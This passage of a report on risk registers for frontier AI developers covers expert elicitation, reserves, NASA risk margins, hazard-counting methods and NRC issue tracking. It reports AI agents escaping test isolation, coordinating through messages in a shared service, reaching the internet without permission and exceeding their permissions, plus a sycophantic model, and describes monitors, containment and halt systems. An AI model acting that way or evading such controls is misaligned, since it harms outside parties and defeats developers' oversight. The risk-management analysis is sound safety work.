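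Some experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Experts should usually give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's, but the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked it.

In the combined results, a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average damage above the range containing the middle half of outcomes. A register that recorded only the median would have missed most of the expected harm.

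Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their results for "current" AI refer to systems from 2025, which newer systems have surpassed. Their model is more useful for showing where experts disagree, because an argument about the number of attackers is easier to settle than one about whether the risk is "high".

### Larger panels and simulated experts

Asking more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk. For each risk, the experts divided 100% between five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030.

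This format revealed differences that an average score would hide. Dangerous AI capabilities and false information had almost the same average severity, 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and false information a 12.8% chance. A register can use this format even when nobody will give a single figure.

However, a single level can cover very different harms. "Severe" physical harm ran from about 100 casualties to a million deaths, so two experts could choose the same level while imagining harms that differed ten-thousandfold. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. These thresholds are very unequal, since $100 billion is only a fifth of GovAI's estimate for one year of cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that differing definitions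 make their results hard to compare with those of forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, which produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Simulating a panel of experts with a language model is cheaper than using human experts, but agreement among the simulated experts can be misleading. When Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did.

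*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found the same narrowness on a question about probability. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers. The models were trained on much of the same text, so a hundred of them may provide only a few independent estimates. They can help draft estimates, but the spread of their answers shouldn't set the width of the range.

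A panel can't estimate a harm its members can't describe. A peer reviewer of Faccia, Petratos and Manni's *The Illusion of Control* (2025) argued that experts can often give informative estimates of supposedly unknown probabilities, but that some problems, including the risks of AI, may be too open-ended for them to list the possible outcomes. Scenarios are one way to give experts something definite to estimate.

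### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that one group should write detailed stories of catastrophes and another should estimate their probability and cost, as insurance underwriters do. The proposal starts from an exercise in which the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The exercise specified the street corner, the time, the wind, 100 pounds of TNT and the amount of radioactive caesium, so insurers could work out which insured buildings and workers were in the path, although nothing like it had ever happened.

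For AI, the proposed cycle has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a company, nonprofit or government body, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
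5. It publishes the story and the revised estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle repeats.

The central calculation is the exposure calculation from an ordinary register entry, with a yearly frequency in place of the probability. The expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, where λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. The agency adds these products across all the risks it has considered. An event expected once in a hundred years, with an average loss of $2 billion, would contribute $20 million a year.

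Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst would underestimate losses by relying on past events alone. If the analyst has a probability π of noticing the imagined risk anyway, the expected error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ. With a 25% chance of noticing it, the analyst would underestimate the yearly loss by $15 million on average.

A third formula gives the variance of the yearly loss as λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the loss from one event. If σ is $3 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $360 million, or 18 times the expected loss, so the average reveals little about the loss in any particular year. A company that set aside $20 million a year would usually have far more than it needed, but on rare occasions it would have far too little.

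Carpenter and colleagues prove results about this model but report no trial of the procedure. They say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful. The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers were asked to estimate losses but not probabilities, which may be harder.

The mathematics doesn't show that the underwriters would be right, either. The error formula compares the other analyst's estimate with the underwriters' own, and the model assumes that mistakes about losses cancel out on average. If the writers and underwriters share a false belief about what AI can do, more rounds won't correct it.

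The underwriters also have to agree on the wider class of events that each scenario represents, because a scenario as detailed as a bomb on one corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. Otherwise, the agency may record a tiny probability for a serious risk, or count the same risk twice because it appears in two scenarios.

Even so, separating the two jobs is a good idea, and a small team can do it too. Someone who has spent a week writing a frightening story is badly placed to judge how likely it is, so two people could write a page each and have two other colleagues judge the likelihood. The team should keep some stories private, since Carpenter and colleagues warn that malicious people or misaligned AI systems could learn from them.

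### Setting a reasonable worst case

Sometimes the experts' ranges remain too wide to use, but staff still have to decide how much emergency capacity to prepare. They can plan for a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of the event that is plausible enough to prepare for. This gives them a definite scenario without having to estimate the whole distribution.

Stating the worst case in physical terms helps in estimating harm. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. This gives engineers a specific claim to examine, though it doesn't prove that such an attack can't happen. Past events can also anchor the estimate.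 GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses two real worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, as reference cases for its July 2026 risk model of worms that damage data.

The main danger is multiplying a worst case by a made-up probability. If somebody enters a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths a year, 1,600 times the entry with a firm expectation of 5. Nobody can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion for such an event, yet the choice would determine the order of the whole register. The opposite mistake is to call a case unreasonable only because nothing that bad has happened before. A worst case should therefore have its own field, with the reasons for not assuming anything worse, and managers should use it to plan responses, not to rank risks.

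### Acting as if a threshold were crossed

A developer can also act without an estimate of harm by assuming that a model is dangerous until evidence rules this out, as OpenAI does for some capability thresholds. This is sensible when waiting could be disastrous and the safeguards are affordable. But the precautions can become expensive, and they may never end if nobody says in advance what evidence would be enough.

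Ruling out a capability takes many tests. If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the test, such as the computing budget. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, giving models ten times as much computing budget improved their results by up to 59%.

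Anterola and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. This rule is easier to audit, but it may trigger safeguards too late if the tests miss an ability.

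### From "impact unknown" to a usable range

One example risk sorted earlier was that users publish a way around a new model's safeguards. This was almost certain to happen, but its impact was unknown because it depended on who used the workaround and for what. The developer can write a separate entry for one use, such as scammers using the workaround to defraud individuals. The harm is then the money victims lose beyond what the same scammers would have taken without the workaround.

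The figures here are illustrations, and each range is one that the estimators are 90% sure of.

| Part | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that scammers run with the workaround | 200 | 1,000 | Records of earlier releases |
| Extra loss per account per week | $500 | $5,000 | Fraud investigators' estimates |
| Weeks until the developer closes the workaround | 2 | 6 | Records of earlier fixes |
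| Share of the money that victims never recover | 80% | 95% | Banks' refund records |

Multiplying all the low ends gives $160,000, and multiplying all the high ends gives $28.5 million. If the parts vary independently, the method for combining ranges gives about $0.5 million to $9.7 million. The high end of that range is roughly twenty times the low end, so the range is still too wide for the harm to count as known.

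Measuring the extra loss per account would narrow the range most. The developer could sample accounts that used an earlier workaround and have researchers survey the people those accounts contacted, comparing losses before and after the workaround was closed. If that narrowed the extra loss per account to between $1,000 and $2,500 a week, the total would be $0.7 million to $6.3 million. This range is just under nine to one, so the impact would count as known. Learning the exact number of accounts instead would leave a range of about thirteen to one, and learning the exact duration would leave about seventeen to one.

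The researchers should survey victims directly, because many never report a scam. *What a fool I was* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) contrasts a record $15.9 billion in reported losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The two figures may not cover the same places or kinds of scam, but if under-reporting explains even a small part of the gap, a range based on police reports alone would be far too low.

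The new range covers only scams. If someone could use the same workaround to attack a hospital, that risk needs a separate entry, and its impact stays "unknown" until someone can estimate it.

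## Allowing for risks that stay unlisted

Even after a careful search, some risks will be missing from the register, and no one can estimate the harm from a risk no one has described. Project managers plan for such surprises by setting money aside. Frontier AI developers can plan for them too, but for most of the harms on their lists, they would need to reserve something other than money.

### Contingency and management reserves

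Projects often have two reserves. *A model to develop and use risk contingency reserve* (Shrivastava, 2014) describes a contingency reserve for risks in the register and a management reserve for risks that nobody has identified.

The contingency reserve is the sum of the exposures in the register, measured in money or time. In one of Shrivastava's examples, a software project has a 75% chance of losing two programmers for 10 working days and a 50% chance of stopping for nine days during a computer upgrade. These risks add 7.5 and 4.5 days, so the manager extends the schedule by 12 days.

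Shrivastava compares this reserve to insurance, which needs a large and varied pool of risks. Two risks are too few. The project will lose 0, 9, 10 or 19 days. If the risks are independent, there is a 37.5% chance that both happen, in which case the project finishes seven days later than the extended schedule allows.

A management reserve can't be calculated this way, because an unidentified risk has no probability or cost to multiply. According to MPUG, a website for project managers, the reserve can be a percentage of the project's estimated cost or a fixed sum. Senior managers usually control it, while the project manager can spend the contingency reserve. The National Academy of Construction's *Contingency vs. Management Reserves* rules out spending the management reserve on ordinary cost overruns or on improvements outside the project's scope. The owner keeps the money if nothing unforeseen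 happens.

Neither reserve covers named risks of unknown impact. For example, users will almost certainly publish a way around a new model's safeguards, but the contingency reserve includes no money for this until somebody can estimate its cost. The management reserve excludes it because it is already in the register. An organisation can fix this by extending the management reserve to such risks and naming the ones it covers.

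### What an AI developer can hold in reserve

Money can cover the cost of a late building, but it can't undo deaths from an attack, and many of the possible victims have no contract with the developer. A developer therefore needs reserves that help it prevent or limit harm once an unexpected problem appears. Four candidates are extra time, a margin below a threshold, restricted access, and the ability to stop a model or return to an earlier version.

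Spare time before a release lets staff investigate something odd without missing a deadline. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that an AI agent OpenAI was training unexpectedly reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 to find the cause. Two spare weeks in a schedule could have allowed for that pause without delaying the release.

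Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. A developer could leave a safety margin by requiring the same safeguards somewhat below each threshold. But the margin has to be larger than the usual jump between models. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% on some test and the developer acts at 55%. If each model scores about 15 points more than the last, one may score 50% and the next 65%, crossing the threshold before the developer has acted. The margin also helps mainly when a listed danger has been underestimated, because the test measures only that danger.

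Restricted access limits how many people can use a new model. The developer can widen access later, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), it gives up this safeguard all at once and can't restore it.

Rolling back a model requires an earlier version that still works and that customers can return to. OpenAI had one when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. However, a rollback doesn't recall an email the model has sent or restore a database it has deleted.

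The construction rule about overruns is worth copying. If a team uses its two spare weeks to fix an ordinary bug, it has no spare time left when a model does something nobody expected. Someone other than the manager responsible for the launch date should decide when to use the reserve, for the same reason that project managers don't usually control the management reserve.

### NASA's allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks

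NASA has a more systematic way to choose the size of a reserve. Its engineers already allowed margins for cost, schedule and weight, but policies on the probability of losing a crew did not require a margin. In 2014, NASA's outside safety advisers called for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk of its new crewed spacecraft and the highest risk NASA would accept. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to estimate from past accidents how large such margins should be.

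In 1982, one group of consultants used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew on a Space Shuttle flight at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another group used accident data and got about 1 in 35. Much later, analysts with a full risk model and knowledge of both Shuttle disasters calculated that the chance on the first flight had been about 1 in 12.

To separate the known risks from the rest, one of the paper's authors removed from that model what people had learned from the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The comparison suggests that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. By the 87th flight, it was still about three times what such an assessment would have shown. These multiples come from a model that uses hindsight. NASA lost only two Shuttles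 in 135 flights, too few to measure how the risk changed from flight to flight.

Of the first five launches of each established uncrewed rocket family that Benjamin and colleagues studied, 28% failed, while the long-run failure rate was about 7%. The early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, began with a total risk about ten times the risk from known causes. The American Atlas began with about three times the risk from known causes. Delta began with almost no risk beyond that from known causes, because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor. For all of these vehicles and the Shuttle, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed new causes of failure as they appeared.

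The pattern for nuclear power is similar but less certain. By the end of 2012, three accidents had melted reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate the US Reactor Safety Study predicted in 1975. With only three accidents, though, chance could account for much of the difference, and the true multiple could plausibly be anything from slightly below 1 to nearly 12.

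Benjamin and colleagues turned these histories into a guide. The first column shows how much to add, as a multiple of the known risk.

| Extra risk | Conditions | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
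| About 2 | New technology and moderate time pressure, or stronger time pressure with safety still first | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Molniya and Soyuz, first 75 flights |

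An engineer uses the guide to work backward from the total risk NASA will accept. If that total is 1 in 100 and the extra risk is four times the known risk, the known risk can be no more than 1 in 500. In a 2014 version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues said that the extra risk was commonly four or five times the known risk.

They use a multiple rather than a fixed amount because a good response to one risk often reduces others. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. A multiple would make less sense if engineers had fixed only the foam.

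The four-fold allowance covers bad estimates of known risks as well as unlisted risks. Before the Challenger accident, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident they knew that foam could damage the Shuttle. They had underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. Both dangers would belong in a register's known-known cell, so someone who used the allowance only for unlisted risks would probably overestimate those risks.

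### Whether the multiple works for AI

A developer racing its rivals to train the largest model yet would fit one of the last two rows of the guide, which would mean multiplying its known risk by five or ten. For most severe AI risks, however, there is no known figure to multiply. Benjamin and colleagues warn that their multiples apply only if the known risk comes from a full assessment, supported by experience with similar systems, and a named risk in the unknown-unknown cell has neither.

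AI models also change much faster than rockets did. The risk halved every 40 flights because engineers kept flying roughly the same vehicle and removing its faults. A developer that replaces its model every few months may introduce new faults before it has found the old ones. Delta gives some reason for optimism, since much of a well-tested model's record may still apply to a new model that differs little from it. But the GPT-4o update that caused sycophancy was also a modest change to an existing product.

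The multiple is more useful for ordinary failures. If a developer's records show a 2% yearly chance that listed causes will stop its paid service for a week, the developer could add four times that for unlisted causes and plan for 10%. This is still a guess, but it has some basis in the history of other complex systems.

### How often a new incident will be of a new type

A developer can also use its own records to estimate how much it has missed. If it has 200 incident reports, sorted by type, and 18 are the only report of their type, Good–Turing estimation gives a 9% chance (18 ÷ 200) that the next report will be of a new type.

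To see why, compare each report with the other 199. For 18 of the 200, no other report has the same type, so the next report should be of a new type about 9% of the time. This estimate is fairly rough at this sample size. If another 10 types appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 15%.

The method works only if each report is like an independent draw from the same mix of incidents. This assumption fails when the product changes. If the 200 reports are about a chatbot, they are little help in predicting what will go wrong once the same company lets a model send emails and move money. The assumption also fails if 20 customers report the same outage, because the repeats make the company's list look more complete than it is.

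The estimate also depends on how staff sort the reports. If they group every case of a model exceeding its permissions into one type, the false police tip and the attack on a software project count as the same type. If they treat every report as its own type, all 200 types appear once and the estimate is 100%. Staff should agree on the types before counting, and keep them the same if they want to compare one year with the next.

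### How many hazards two teams have missed

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many hazards a search has missed. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and check how many fish in a later catch have marks. For hazards, two teams examine the same system separately. One team might find 40 hazards and the other 30, with 12 on both lists.

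The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 hazards, or 30%. If it found 30% of all hazards, then its own 30 are 30% of the total, so the total is 100:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 42 unlisted. This estimate is imprecise because the teams' lists share only 12 hazards. A standard correction for small samples reduces the estimated total to about 97, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129, so between 7 and 71 hazards could still be unlisted.

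The calculation is valid only if the teams work independently and every hazard is about equally easy to find. AI safety teams are unlikely to meet either condition, because they read the same papers, know the same famous incidents and may use the same language model to suggest ideas. Shared knowledge increases the overlap between their lists. If the teams had 20 hazards in common, the estimated total would fall to 60, of which they would have found 50, and their search would look nearly complete. Hazards that neither team could have imagined don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would still be 60 even if there were another hundred of them.

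Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. Dividing the work makes it too high, because if one team concentrates on hacking and the other on medical advice, they will list few of the same hazards. The best arrangement is to give two teams with different training the same system and the same instructions, and keep them apart until they finish. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard, ideally without knowing which total the company would prefer.

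### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer has made 300 comparable deployments without a severe surprise. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the rate of such surprises at three divided by the number of trials, or 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. This is a shortcut for the exact calculation used earlier for the five incidents, at the same 95% confidence level.

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But even a 1% rate would be serious for a company that plans to keep deploying models, because it would mean a 63% chance of at least one severe surprise in the next 100 deployments.

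The word "comparable" causes most of the trouble. If the 300 deployments are really 10 models with 30 customers each, and severe surprises come from flaws in the model, there have been only 10 trials. The upper limit is then about 26%. If there was just one model, it is 95%. (The rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers, so these figures use the exact calculation.)

A new model isn't another trial of the same system, because it may have capabilities that earlier models lacked. If ten models were safe but couldn't break into another company's computers, their record provides little evidence about an eleventh that can. In its guidelines for safety cases, OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

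None of these calculations takes account of severity. The 9% of incidents that are new might all be minor, such as a chatbot being rude in a new way, or one of them might kill thousands of people. The same is true of the 42 missing hazards. Multiplying either number by an average loss from past incidents is therefore unjustified.

The estimates are more useful for deciding whether to keep looking. An estimate of 42 missing hazards is a good reason to search again, even if the real number is 20 or 70. If the estimate is only two, that is a weak reason to stop, because the people searching could all have missed the same hazards.

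### A probability for "none of the above"

Counting methods estimate the chance of some new type of event without describing the event. Philosophers disagree about whether such a chance makes sense when there is nothing to count.

If a Bayesian team divides 100% of its belief among the possibilities it has listed, it has in effect ruled out everything else. To avoid this, the team can add a catch-all hypothesis, such as "a severe event not on our list happens this year", and give it its own probability.

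Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson provide some support for this in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a short book about reasoning with unknown possibilities. They argue that people can't know what they have failed to think of, but do seem to learn which situations are more likely to produce such surprises. Rocket engineers, for example, have reason to expect more surprises from a new design than from the 200th flight of an old one. This seems enough to justify at least a rough probability of a surprise.

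The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon objected in 1990 that nobody can say how likely new evidence would be if a catch-all hypothesis were true, because the catch-all includes theories that nobody has thought of. A Bayesian needs that likelihood to update the hypothesis's probability.

The objection matters in practice. Suppose a developer assigns a 10% probability to a new model having some unlisted danger, and open-ended red teaming then finds nothing. The probability falls only to about 9% if testers would miss such a danger 90% of the time, but to about 2% if they would miss it 20% of the time. Both results assume that testers never raise a false alarm. The developer has no good way to tell which miss rate to use, since it depends on what the danger is.

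Salmon's solution was to compare named hypotheses with each other and leave out the catch-all. That works for a scientist choosing between two theories, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the total risk is acceptable, not which listed risk is largest.

Carpenter and colleagues have a more basic worry. They argue that people can assign probabilities only to events they can describe and tell apart, and that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the outcomes. They acknowledge that not every probability theorist agrees.

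The objection seems too strong when applied to the catch-all's probability. If a team seals its list in January, people can check in December whether a severe event occurred that wasn't on it. Two people could bet on the result if they first agreed what counts as severe and who decides whether an event matches an entry. But Carpenter and colleagues are right about impact, because a bet on whether something unlisted will happen doesn't indicate how many people it will hurt.

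A developer can therefore reasonably use a rough catch-all probability, such as "between 1% and 10%", if it has some record of past surprises to base it on. Without that record, the number would be no better than the "Low" in OpenAI's sample scorecard. The developer shouldn't calculate an exposure for the catch-all or rank it against other entries, because the catch-all has no impact value to multiply by the probability.

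Steele and Stefánsson also reject the general rule that discovering a new possibility should never change the relative probabilities of the old ones. When a surprise occurs, it can therefore be a mistake to move some probability from the catch-all to the newly discovered risk and leave the other entries alone. From the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI learned that agents from separate tests could cooperate. This gave it a new risk to list, but also reason to think that escapes from isolation were more likely than before.

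### Safeguards that do not depend on the cause

Some safeguards require a developer to know what it is guarding against. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five current practices: filtering training data, adjusting models after their initial training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Filtering requires knowing which data is dangerous, but a developer can limit who uses a model without knowing what they might do with it.

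Staged release, containment, monitoring and the power to halt all have this advantage to some degree. OpenAI combines several of them in what it calls defence in depth, so that if one layer fails, another may prevent the harm or at least alert somebody.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. If each of three layers fails in one dangerous event out of ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail in one event out of a thousand. If the same weakness defeats all three, they all fail in one event out of ten, and the extra layers add no protection. In the Hugging Face case, the isolation failed during tests where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors, so little else was in place to catch the failure.

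In a staged release, a developer first gives a new model to a small group, looks for problems, and then lets more people use it. If 1,000 people have access and the model harms only its users, at most 1,000 people are affected. This limit doesn't hold for harm that spreads, because one user could release a virus or a computer worm that reaches millions.

A trial with a small group of users, like a small sample of replayed conversations, will probably miss rare problems. Slow harms are even harder to detect, since a two-week trial won't show what happens to people who rely on a chatbot for a year. The main drawback of a trial is that it delays wider release, and the model might have helped some of the people who have to wait.

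Some harm can happen before a staged release begins. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The breach of Hugging Face came from models under test, so a staged release would not have prevented it.

A model with no internet connection can't directly attack outside companies, whatever might lead it to try. After the breach, OpenAI began training its frontier models without live internet access, inside several separate barriers. It has its strongest models continually try to get through them, according to 日本時事新聞. Containment slows researchers down and makes some abilities harder to study, because they can't observe how an agent behaves on the internet if it has no access.

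Containment also has to end before anyone can use the model for ordinary work. When OpenAI's staff start using a model outside the research environment, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. Containment also does not prevent harm from the model's answers, such as bad medical advice.

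Monitoring can catch an event that nobody predicted, but only if it looks wrong to a person or a classifier. One of OpenAI's methods is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which works better when the model writes down its intention to cheat. A flattering chatbot with happy users might not look suspicious, so the effectiveness of monitoring depends more on the cause of the event than that of containment does.

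It also takes a lot of computing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system covers all use of Astra, as well as training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing this activity represents, so the total computing the system requires is unclear.

False alarms add to the work of monitoring. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000. Staff would have to check 100 false alarms a day, which would take 50 hours at half an hour each. People who have cleared 99 harmless alerts may not look closely at the next one. A less sensitive monitor would save staff time but miss more harmful actions.

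OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself fails. Stopping on failure is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes computing time and frustrates researchers. It would be riskier for a model that a hospital relies on, because stopping the model could hurt patients. Such a system also can't stop copies that other people run on their own computers.

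The 35-second figure also leaves out the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's contact with the outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that. Some of the delay may have been technical, but a faster switch would not have helped while staff were working out what was happening. A developer can measure the whole delay with a drill that begins when an ambiguous alert goes to whoever is on duty and ends when the model stops.

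## Recording, reviewing and escalating uncertain risks

A manager can't rank an entry by exposure when its impact is unknown, but a deadline and a person who has to report back are usually enough to bring it up at meetings. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises organisations to consider keeping difficult-to-assess risks in a risk register. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that the frontier AI community is in some ways well placed to keep hazard logs, because developers already publish test results and system cards. But a system card describes one model around the time of its release, so developers keeping a hazard log would also have to track each hazard until somebody has dealt with it.

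Little has been published on how AI developers should record, review and escalate uncertain risks. Ziosi and colleagues left recording, monitoring and review out of their survey to keep its scope manageable. Regulators in other fields have more experience with these tasks, including with what goes wrong.

### A nuclear regulator's register

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept a register of unresolved safety issues since the late 1970s. An issue qualifies only if it affects at least two facilities or licence holders. Anyone can propose one, including members of the public, who fill in a form on the agency's website. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015) sets out three stages:

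| Stage | What staff do | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Check the proposal against seven criteria | 9 to 18 months |
| Assessment | Judge how much the issue matters and propose a response | 1 to 3 years |
| Implementation | Change rules or guidance if necessary, then inspect the plants | 5 to 10 years |

Staff first check whether the danger is immediate. If it isn't, they record why the plants can keep operating in the meantime and review that justification each time the issue moves to the next stage. They also tell whoever proposed the issue the outcome of each stage.

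The NRC's handling of one electrical hazard shows how hard it can be to deal with an unknown impact in such a register. From 2014 to 2016, the agency ran experiments on high-energy arcing faults, which are explosive failures of electrical equipment. The NRC's *Path Forward for Regulatory Treatment of High Energy Arcing Fault Tests Results* reports that, in tests with aluminium parts, the damage appeared to spread further than official guidance predicted. Staff opened an entry for the hazard in March 2016.

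Proposed generic issue PRE-GI-018 stayed open for more than five years. *Closure of Proposed Generic Issue PRE-GI-018* (Furstenau, 2021) then removed it from the NRC's generic issues programme because reviewers could not determine how serious the risk was without more long-term research. The fifth of the NRC's seven criteria excludes such issues. The removal left the programme with no active issues, according to the NRC's *Summary Status of Active Generic Issues*.

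The NRC took a risk off its register because the impact was unknown, but another office took it over, using a procedure for making decisions with the best information available. Within eleven months, Rodriguez and Weerakkody (2022) concluded in *High Energy Arcing Faults LIC-504 Team Recommendations* that no new requirements were necessary.

Their team applied an improved method, based on the earlier experiments, to two plants. At one, the estimated chance that an arcing fault would damage the reactor core fell from about 1 in 71,000 a year to 1 in 450,000. At the other, it rose from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 29,000. The team also found too little evidence to treat aluminium differently from copper. Faults in some of the ducts that enclose electrical conductors turned out to be a larger concern than aluminium. Staff were right to record the unexpected damage, but they put a doubtful explanation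 of it in the entry's title.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Screening and Assessment of Proposed Generic Issues* (2019) found more ordinary faults. It examined six proposals, five of which the NRC had closed for failing the criteria. Initial screening took between 11 and 198 days, and three proposals missed the two-month target. One internal rule set that target, while another required only a "prompt" review. Three of the six files on the programme's website lacked at least one required document. The NRC also did not track the programme's staff time, so it had no good way of knowing what the register cost.

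### Two specimen entries

An AI developer can avoid the trouble with the fifth criterion by accepting "impact unknown" as a normal state for an entry, if the entry has a deadline. The first entry below is a named risk of unknown impact. The second is an observation that nobody has yet connected to a risk, written as OpenAI's staff might have written it in late May 2026, when a team noticed agents in separate tests exchanging messages. The first signals and the 0.15% come from OpenAI's publications, and the rest is illustrative.

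| Field | Named risk | Unexplained observation |
|---|---|---|
| Event or observation | During 2027, people who rely on the chatbot for emotional support become lonelier or more unwell than they would have been without it | Agents in separate tests are leaving each other messages in a shared software service, and some have reached the internet without permission |
| First signal | August 2024: some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model | Late May 2026; the owner will search the logs for earlier cases |
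| What is unknown | How much harm the reliance adds, and whether reliance alone counts as harm | Why the agents do this, what they share, and what harm could follow |
| Range, if any | Frequency: about 0.15% of users in a given week. Harm: none | None |
| Next observation | First results, by 31 March 2027, of a study comparing heavy users with similar people who don't use a chatbot | A full reading of the messages and a list of the outside addresses reached, by 4 June |
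| Owner | Head of user wellbeing research | Head of test infrastructure |
| Reason for continuing meanwhile | The chatbot points people in distress to human help, and a sudden withdrawal could hurt some users | Staff check the tests' outside connections every day |
| Deadline | 30 April 2027: set a range, add a safeguard or close the entry | 11 June 2026: name a risk, show that the behaviour is harmless, or stop the tests |
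| Event that forces escalation | The study finds heavy users doing worse by an agreed margin, or a court links a death to the chatbot | Messages reappear after staff remove them, or the service fails without explanation |

The deadline is separate from the next observation because studies run late. If the wellbeing study has no results by 30 April, the reviewers still have to make a decision, even if they only add a cautious safeguard and wait for the data.

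The escalation event in the second entry benefits from hindsight, since the service did crash on 4 July. Setting a deadline required no knowledge of the crash, and any two-week deadline set in late May would have put the messages in front of decision-makers about three weeks before it. They might still have judged the behaviour harmless, but they would have had to write that judgement down.

The "Reason for continuing" field comes from the NRC's procedure. Without it, staff can leave a risky activity running simply because nobody has finished investigating it. Daily checks are a fairly weak reason for continuing, and a reviewer should say so.

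People should be able to report something odd without filling in nine fields. In June 2026, the European Food Safety Authority agreed to explore a simplified form for reporting signs of new chemical risks, with further details to follow gradually (EFSA, 2026). An AI developer could ask the reporter only for the observation, its date and a way to reply, and give the owner a week to complete the rest.

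### Adding and reviewing entries

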